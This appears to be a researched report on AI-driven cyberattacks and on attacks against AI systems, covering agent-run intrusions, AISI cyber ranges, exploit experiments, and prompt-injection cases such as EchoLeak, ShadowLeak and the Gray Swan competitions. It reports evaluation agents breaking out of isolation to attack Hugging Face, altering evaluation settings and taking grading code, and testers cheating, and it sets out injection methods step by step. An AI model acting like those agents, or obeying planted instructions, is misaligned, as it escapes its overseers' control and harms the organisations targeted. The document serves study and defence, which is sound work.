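Another number from the campaign, more than 2,250 tenants, is best read as a count of targets rather than break-ins. A tenant is one organisation's separate area in a cloud service. Microsoft wrote that ARTEX allowed the group to "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute", a line quoted by Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. The FBI's PDF says the attack "enabled access" to these tenants, which would mean more than 2,250 break-ins. But JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a copy of the alert that a Kansas news site published six days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins". The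 second wording fits Microsoft's statement better, and the FBI may have corrected its text.

The rate of attempts is also weak evidence of AI. The 2,900 attempts a minute were spread over 2,250 tenants, or about 1.3 a minute for each, and simple scripts could do that long before LLMs existed. An agent would more likely have helped by working out what each stolen credential could open and what to do next. Huntress, a security company with its own data on the attack, reached a similar view. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the evidence as consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent, and sums it up as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator".

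#### Who else uses ARTEX

ARTEX's users range from criminals to state espionage groups. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, criminals stole personal information about some 67,000 people. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the framework, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group. Microsoft says they use it to speed up work they already did, such as reconnaissance, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

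Amazon found that attackers with links to China used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then used those credentials to run the agents that stole more. Greig reports that CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, concluded that such frameworks had gone from experiments to sustained operations with "minimal human intervention". Running agents on stolen credentials lowers the cost of an attack, but its effect on speed is less clear. If somebody else pays for the model, an attacker can afford to let agents try thousands of unpromising targets.

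The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complicated attacks on many targets at once. The JadePuffer case partly supports this, although the operator used a different system and the attack would not have been profitable. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so its success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same framework.

#### Noise

Google's analysts observed that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". An agent that quickly tries many approaches produces a lot of unusual traffic and leaves traces of its code behind. A careful human intruder might wait days between steps to avoid this. The FBI's alert describes one agent that catalogued more than 110,000 users, computers and other items in a victim's directory. It also says the victim's security software blocked attempts to move to the servers that control the network.

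The noise helps defenders only if they can act on it in time. If an attack takes three hours and a company's staff read the alert after four, it makes no difference how obvious the attack was. The FBI also warns that the speed of ARTEX leaves little time for a coordinated response. Google's analysts expect defenders to lose the advantage of noise as better models and tools make the agents quieter. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had already advised companies on dealing with "machine-speed intrusions".

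On 5 December the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a broader move towards largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. It also lists signs of an AI agent, including quickly changing failed requests and using newly found passwords, both of which JadePuffer's agent did.

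### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human attacker had chosen the victim. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

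METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation more than to steal the answers. OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), describes a related breach on 19 July. Five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

The humans in this case set the task and built the environment that was supposed to contain the agents, but no person intended to attack Hugging Face. The time from intent to execution, which is hard to measure even for a criminal gang, therefore has no obvious starting point. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California, which sued the company in November, alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

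This case also has the best evidence that AI did the work, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and METR could examine their reasoning. Sysdig had to infer an agent's presence from its code and timing, and Google had to interpret the contents of an exposed server. Seven hundred agents worked on one target, and almost no criminal group could match that with people. But the figures measure only scale, not how long a human team would have needed for the same break-in.

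### How often it happens and how much time it saves

Together, these cases show that AI agents can carry out most of an intrusion on real systems. The evidence includes customer sessions examined by a model provider, captured code examined by a security firm, and an attacker's server examined by Google. Because these observers relied on different evidence, an error by one would not invalidate the others' findings.

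No one knows how common such intrusions are. Counts of ARTEX installations give only a rough idea of its spread. The FBI cites researchers who found more than 1,600 control panels open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program. The second count covers almost six months, which may explain much of the difference. Both counts include installations run by researchers and legitimate testers but miss any behind a firewall. ThreatRoundup adds that the FBI's December announcement does not say how many incidents there were.

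The public cases are also not a representative sample. Noisy agents are easier to catch than patient people, so investigators may see a larger share of the intrusions carried out by agents than of those carried out by people. But they often recognise an agent only because its operator made a mistake, as exploit_agent's operator did by leaving the server open. The first effect would make ag

 intrusions seem more common than they are, the second would make them seem less common, and nobody can yet tell which is larger.

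The published times have a similar weakness. JadePuffer's 31 seconds cover one repair within an intrusion, while Storm-0940's three hours run from first targeting to privileged access. The credential theft in Google's September report took under six hours, including preparation. All three times come from attacks that somebody found fast enough to report, and none is paired with a similar attack carried out without AI.

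Storm-0940 might allow a partial comparison. The group had been breaking into organisations for about five years before ARTEX existed, and Microsoft may hold records of some of those intrusions. If Microsoft published how long the group took to get privileged access in all its successful break-ins before and after the change of tools, including the slow ones, readers could see roughly how much faster the group has become. The comparison would be only partial because the group may also have changed its targets and other methods in the same year.

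## Experiments on how fast AI can attack

In an experiment, researchers can give an AI agent and a human expert the same target, repeat the attempt, and change only the model or its budget. Real intrusions don't allow this kind of comparison. Experiments are less realistic, though, because test networks often have nobody defending them and the agent doesn't have to find a victim or get paid.

### Simulated company networks

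The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An AI agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of successes. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control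 system that no model had completed before.

These two ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In December 2026, AISI published results from three new ranges with stronger security. It compared Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives the counts and says the new ranges include basic protections such as real-time antivirus software.

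| Range | Model | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | None |

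So basic protections don't reliably stop these agents. But antivirus software is much easier to get past than a security team that watches the network and removes intruders. With ten attempts per model, the difference between three successes and two is too small to show which model is better.

An agent's results depend on how much computing its operator pays for. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower*. Each doubling of the computing budget brought a similar gain in progress, and the gains stopped at no budget tested. AISI's later tests allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A better-funded attacker could get further than the test results suggest.

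Other features of the tests may make the agents look more capable than they are. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the goal through a shortcut in the test software hasn't shown that it could reach it in a real network.

AISI also runs a larger set of short, separate tasks to estimate each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Epoch AI, a research organisation,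 combined results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how fast the model works. A model with a horizon of one hour can usually do work that takes an expert an hour, but it might need three minutes or three hours. Most of the human times are experts' estimates, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the task set can no longer measure how capable those models are.

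### Twenty hours of expert work

AISI reports its range results in attempts and tokens, so comparing agents with human experts in hours requires assumptions. Suppose each attempt on The Last Ones takes an agent five hours, whether or not it succeeds, and a human expert always succeeds in 20 hours.

| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
| Average attempts per success | 3.3 | 1.7 |
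| Agent's hours per success | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Hours saved compared with an expert | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Longest attempt at which the agent still saves time | 6 hours | 12 hours |

The last row doesn't depend on the five-hour assumption. If the newer version needs less than 12 hours per attempt, it is faster than the expert even when it has to start again after each failure. An attacker could also run ten copies at once. At the newer version's success rate, at least one would almost certainly finish, so the job would take about five hours.

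The calculation leaves out the time spent choosing a target and getting in, because the agent starts inside the network. In the invented attack on a freight company, those steps took 9 days and 17 hours. If the attacker then needed 20 hours of expert work inside the network and an agent reduced that to 8.3 hours, the whole attack would be less than 5% shorter, but defenders would have less than half as long to respond.

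The range also does not require the attacker to evade detection. An agent that paused between steps as long as careful intruders do would lose most of its speed advantage, and running ten copies would make the attack easier to detect. The range does not require the attacker to make money either. An extortionist has to persuade the victim to pay, which can take days no matter how quickly the data was stolen.

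### Agents against professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among smaller agents and checks their findings before reporting them.

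ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its eleven reports (82%) identified real weaknesses. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. Most of the older agent systems did worse than most of the people. The agents raised more false alarms than the people and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen.

The study is better evidence about productivity than about the speed of an attack. The professionals had up to 10 hours of active work, whereas a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks, so the short limit may have favoured an agent that can check many machines at once. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. With only ten professionals, the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests, and ARTEMIS might have ranked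 first or fifth against a different ten.

AISI had a similar experience in 2026, when its engineers used AI models to look for vulnerabilities in the institute's own research platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The whole project used less than £1,000. But AISI found that it needed its most experienced engineers to judge which reports were important. Reviewing the platform's source code with AI was easy to set up but took more human time than any other approach. An attacker has an easier job, because they need only one way in and can try again after a false lead.

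### From published flaw to working exploit

Exploit experiments are directly relevant to time-to-exploit because they measure how long a model needs to produce an exploit once a flaw or its patch is public. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-Genie, a group of AI agents that reads a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software and tries to produce an exploit that demonstrably works. It succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws, or 51%. On average, each success took 18 minutes and cost $2.

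Those averages exclude failed attempts, which an attacker would also have to pay for. Failed attempts averaged up to 35 minutes and $4. With nearly one failure for every success, each working exploit required up to about 52 minutes and $6. That is still very fast, but CVE-Genie attacked software it had set up itself, as did some of the PHP2Shell exploits that failed on ordinary servers.

Browsers and operating systems are harder targets, and the results on them changed quickly during 2026. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into exploits in only two cases, after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had switched off some of the browser's protections. Mythos Preview later built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic also gave it 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose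 source code isn't public. It built an attack from 8 of them that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker who already has limited access to a machine could use such an exploit to take it over.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on a larger scale. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of Linux and built 948 working exploits. Both companies have an interest in showing that their models are powerful, and the number of successful exploits doesn't show how long each one took.

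Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox in its source code before it sends the finished update to users, and researchers call the interval between the two the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used fixes published during the patch gap to attack six recent Firefox releases. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the computer. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and that the model worked without human help in an offline test environment.

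The model needed between 12 and 48 hours for each release, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), an article on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. If the patch gap is longer than two days, that would be fast enough to attack users before the update reached them. The article also reports that the model used a flaw that nobody had yet made public to get out of the closed environment in which Firefox displays web pages, and that it found this flaw again each time. The published fixes therefore supplied only part of the attack. Mozilla fixed the undisclosed flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it.

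The same approach failed against Chrome, even though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on it, roughly a hundred times the cost of one Firefox attack. A result from one browser can't be generalized to all software. The phrase "working exploits" in Ament and colleagues' title is accurate for Firefox, but a company can't conclude from it that every patch it receives will be followed by an attack two days later.

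None of these experiments timed people on the same flaws. In the PHP2Shell episode, a skilled human team needed less than a day for its exploit, so a model that takes 12 to 48 hours isn't necessarily faster than the best people. But few teams in the world can build a browser exploit, while anyone with $1,000 and the right set-up could start several models at once. Attackers would then exploit more flaws soon after disclosure, even if the fastest exploit came no sooner than before.

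### Phishing and beginners

The click rates that Virtualization Review reported for AI-automated and ordinary phishing probably come from a small trial. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups. Of those who received generic spam, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who received messages that an AI had researched and written. But the click rate was also 54% for messages written by human experts, and it was 56% for AI messages that a person had edited.

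The trial therefore suggests that AI matched experts, and that personal messages did much better than generic ones. With about 25 people per group, each percentage could easily be off by 20 points, so AI might be somewhat better or worse than experts. Heiding and Lermen ran a later test with the news agency Reuters in 2025, sending AI-written messages to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked, but the test had no human-written messages for comparison.

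In a 2023 test, IBM staff used ChatGPT to write a convincing phishing message in five minutes, a task that usually took their own team about 16 hours. They sent the AI's message and one written by the team to about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company, and 14% clicked on the team's message, compared with 11% for the AI's.

The evidence on beginners is older still. Wan, Nikolaidis, Song and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, gave hacking exercises to 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts. Each person did one exercise with only the internet and another with the internet and Meta's Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. But Llama 3 could only give advice, and the person had to carry out each step. An agent like those on AISI's ranges carries out the steps itself, so a beginner's lack of skill matters less, at least until something goes wrong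 that the beginner can't recognise. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to what beginners can do with today's agents.

### How soon anyone can download the same abilities

Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. These controls work only until attackers can use an equally good model elsewhere, and several groups have estimated how long that will take. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

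The two estimates differ partly because they start counting at different points. AISI compares release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the ranges, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

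Epoch AI estimates how long ago the best closed models were at the level of today's best open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 in Epoch's combined cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting back from October gives Epoch's estimate of six to seven months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so counting back from its release, as in AISI's method, would give a gap of only four to five months. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

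Anthropic's own tests suggest a similar gap. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which was about four months older, and that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass. In the latest comparison, on AISI's new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

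A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can ban an attacker who runs it on a private computer. Restricting a new closed model therefore delays attackers by roughly half a year at the recent pace, which gives defenders that long to prepare. The delay could shrink or grow, and it doesn't apply to attackers who steal access to the closed model.

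Developers could try to keep hacking skills out of their models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. But the model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges and refused none of the tasks, and AISI needed no tricks to get it to comply. If AISI tested the published weights, the model kept much of its hacking ability after the data was removed.

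*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many networks and give up on the well-defended ones.

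## Why enterprise AI systems can be attacked, and what tests show

An assistant built on an LLM receives its owner's instructions, the employee's question and any documents it has looked up as one continuous text. Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the instructions it should follow and the material it should only use as information. If an attacker can get a sentence into the text, the model may follow it as if the owner had written it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it can work even when the surrounding program has no bugs.

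### Commands and data in one text

Databases have had a similar problem. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into a command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can make the database reveal or change its contents. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's words separately. The database never treats those words as a command.

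In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs lack the separation between instructions and data that prevents SQL injection. An LLM only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label part of that text as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the label is just more text, and the training works only most of the time. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. OpenAI conceded much the same that month, according to The Decoder.

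This argument doesn't imply that most attacks work. A model with no boundary between commands and data might still ignore 999 of every 1,000 planted instructions, but nothing guarantees that it will ignore them all. David C's forecast is less certain. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to use SQL, and he warns of a similar wave of breaches if companies add LLMs to most of their software without planning for injection.

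Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the AI system, for example to make a clinic's assistant show another patient's records. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the instructions in something it will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's software to approve it. Indirect injection exposes a company to far more potential attackers, because anyone who can email it can try.

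### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack on it, which they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot.
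2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the email and adds it to the text that the model reads.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive details from the employee's other material and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program tries to display the image and requests that address, which delivers the details to the attacker.

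The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so researchers call the attack "zero-click". But it worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, and the attacker could not control when that happened.

Aim Security's researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outside links, and its rule about which websites could supply images. Only the first failure comes from the way LLMs work. The other two were ordinary gaps in web security, and if the rule about images had held, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link.

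Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and said it knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use, not that it had victims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5.

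*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the employee to click a link. Microsoft took until July to fix it. ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A planted email could make Deep Research search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring at the user's company might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. In all three cases, the fix blocked one way for data to leave, but the model could still mistake content for instructions.

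### Private data, outside content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three. Copilot could read private files, an email from outside gave the model the attacker's instructions, and the program sent the details out when it loaded an image.

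Companies find it hard to give up any of the three. An email assistant that can't read messages from outside, for example, is of little use. It can also be hard to recognise that a system is able to send data out, since few people think of displaying an image as sending data. Coding tools often have all three kinds of access too. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in text too small to see. The tool collected passwords and code from the developer's files, then used its browser to send them to another site.

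Willison's rule covers data theft, but an attacker who has no way to get data out can still do other damage. In one test scenario, a planted email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. An agent that can approve payments or delete files is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### What agents add

According to David C, a company should assume that a successful injection gives an attacker the equivalent of direct access to the agent's tools. The damage therefore depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do. Many agents hold standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks and often give access to more than any one task needs. An agent set up to file invoices might also be able to read the whole finance mailbox. If it follows a planted instruction there, the company's records show an authorised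 account doing something it has permission to do.

Stored memory can make an injection last. Some agents save notes about the user's preferences or past work and read them at the start of later tasks. If an agent saves a planted instruction as a note, the agent may follow that instruction weeks later, after the company has deleted the email that contained it. Someone who examines only the later task will find no outside content that explains the agent's behaviour.

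Attackers can also put instructions in the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. These descriptions are in ordinary language, and the model reads them to decide which tool to use. It may follow instructions in a malicious server's description even if it never uses the tool described. Checking the descriptions before installing a server helps only if they stay the same, and the server's operator may be able to change them later.

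When agents exchange messages, one agent can also inject instructions into another. OpenAI tested this after its agents used an unauthorised message board during the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent can reach a simulated message board, where posts urge it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% of trials and followed the instructions in 52%. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 27% and 0%. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often it would happen in a company. But the difference between the two models shows that training can greatly reduce it.

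### Attacks that need no prompt

AI systems also have the same kinds of flaws as other software. JadePuffer's agent got in through a flaw in Langflow and didn't have to deceive a model. If a company leaves a model server open to the internet without a password, an outsider can just as easily run the model at the company's expense and may be able to read what employees send it.

Poisoned files are a form of supply-chain attack. Companies download models and supporting software packages from public sites, and some model file formats can contain program code that runs when someone loads the file. An attacker can also train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase. A scan for malicious code wouldn't find this hidden behaviour, because it is in the model's numerical weights.

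A figure for "attacks on AI systems" can combine all of these with prompt injection, although they need different remedies. A patch can completely remove a flaw in a server, as with any other software, but a company can only make prompt injection less likely to work and limit the damage when it does.

### Two public competitions

The largest tests of prompt injection are competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for their developers. In March and April 2025, it offered $171,800 in prizes to anyone who could make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. The agents had simulated tools and jobs in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Participants could attack directly in conversation or plant instructions in material an agent would read, such as a log entry.

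Gray Swan's next large competition tested only indirect injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

| | 2025 competition | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
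| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last row is calculated from the totals. The second competition used different models and scenarios and defined success more strictly, so that row doesn't show that models failed to improve.

In the first competition, participants eventually broke every model in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. Both figures are above the 3.4% in the table, probably because the researchers counted successes per session, and a session can include several attempts. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. A likely reason is that developers had trained their models mainly to refuse improper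 requests from users, while text from a tool looked like a normal part of the task.

The researchers then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single try succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 tries, most models failed in nearly all the scenarios. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

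In the second competition, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used business tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues ran the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 against the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A criminal could therefore develop an attack against one product and use it against companies that have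 bought another.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to design the second competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. The companies had an interest in how their models ranked. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and staff from the British and American government testing institutes also took part.

### Newer models

Gray Swan turned the attacks from its 2026 competitions into a standard test, and developers now publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, both published in September. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios.

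| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 27.0% |

The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks, 1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its protections against prompt injection. Small differences between the companies' results therefore mean little. The improvement between model generations is larger and easier to trust, since OpenAI's rate fell by more than two-thirds from Sol to Astra.

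Measured success rates also depend on which attacks a test includes. In July, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. By September, the figure was 4.8%. Gray Swan's test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, which probably explains most of the rise.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI model that it trained to write prompt injections. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train Sol, and it continued that approach with Astra. The Gray Swan result is therefore a better guide to how well the models would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

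A fixed test contains only attacks written for other models, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. Without specific protection against injection, Opus 5 followed the planted instructions in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate for the same model and scenarios rose to 90.93%. A low rate may therefore only mean that the attacker was weak. Anthropic considers the stronger version a stress test, because no real attacker could practise on the exact situation beforehand.

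Fable 5.1's results against Shade show how one safeguard can weaken another. To prevent misuse, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests to Fable 5.1 that look like hacking. The first version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and the second in 56.87%. Every successful attack was against the older model, which answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response in the first test. Shade failed on every request that Fable 5.1 answered itself, 369 in the first test and 2,826 in the second. A company that bought Fable 5.1 would get both models, so the overall success rates are the relevant ones for similar work.

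The same product resisted attacks much better outside coding. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts when the agent operated a computer through its screen. In a separate test of web browsing, professional testers succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. Both tests also left out the protections that Anthropic normally adds.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who keeps trying can have a good chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

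| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the second competition, an attacker would have an even chance after about 140 attempts.

However, the formula often overstates the danger because real attempts are not independent. At 9.26% per attempt, Shade should have broken all 40 of Fable 5.1's coding scenarios within 200 attempts each, but it broke only 31. The 9.26% average combines scenarios where attacks often work with others where they never do. If an attack always worked in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, for example, the average would be 10%, but more attempts would not break a second scenario.

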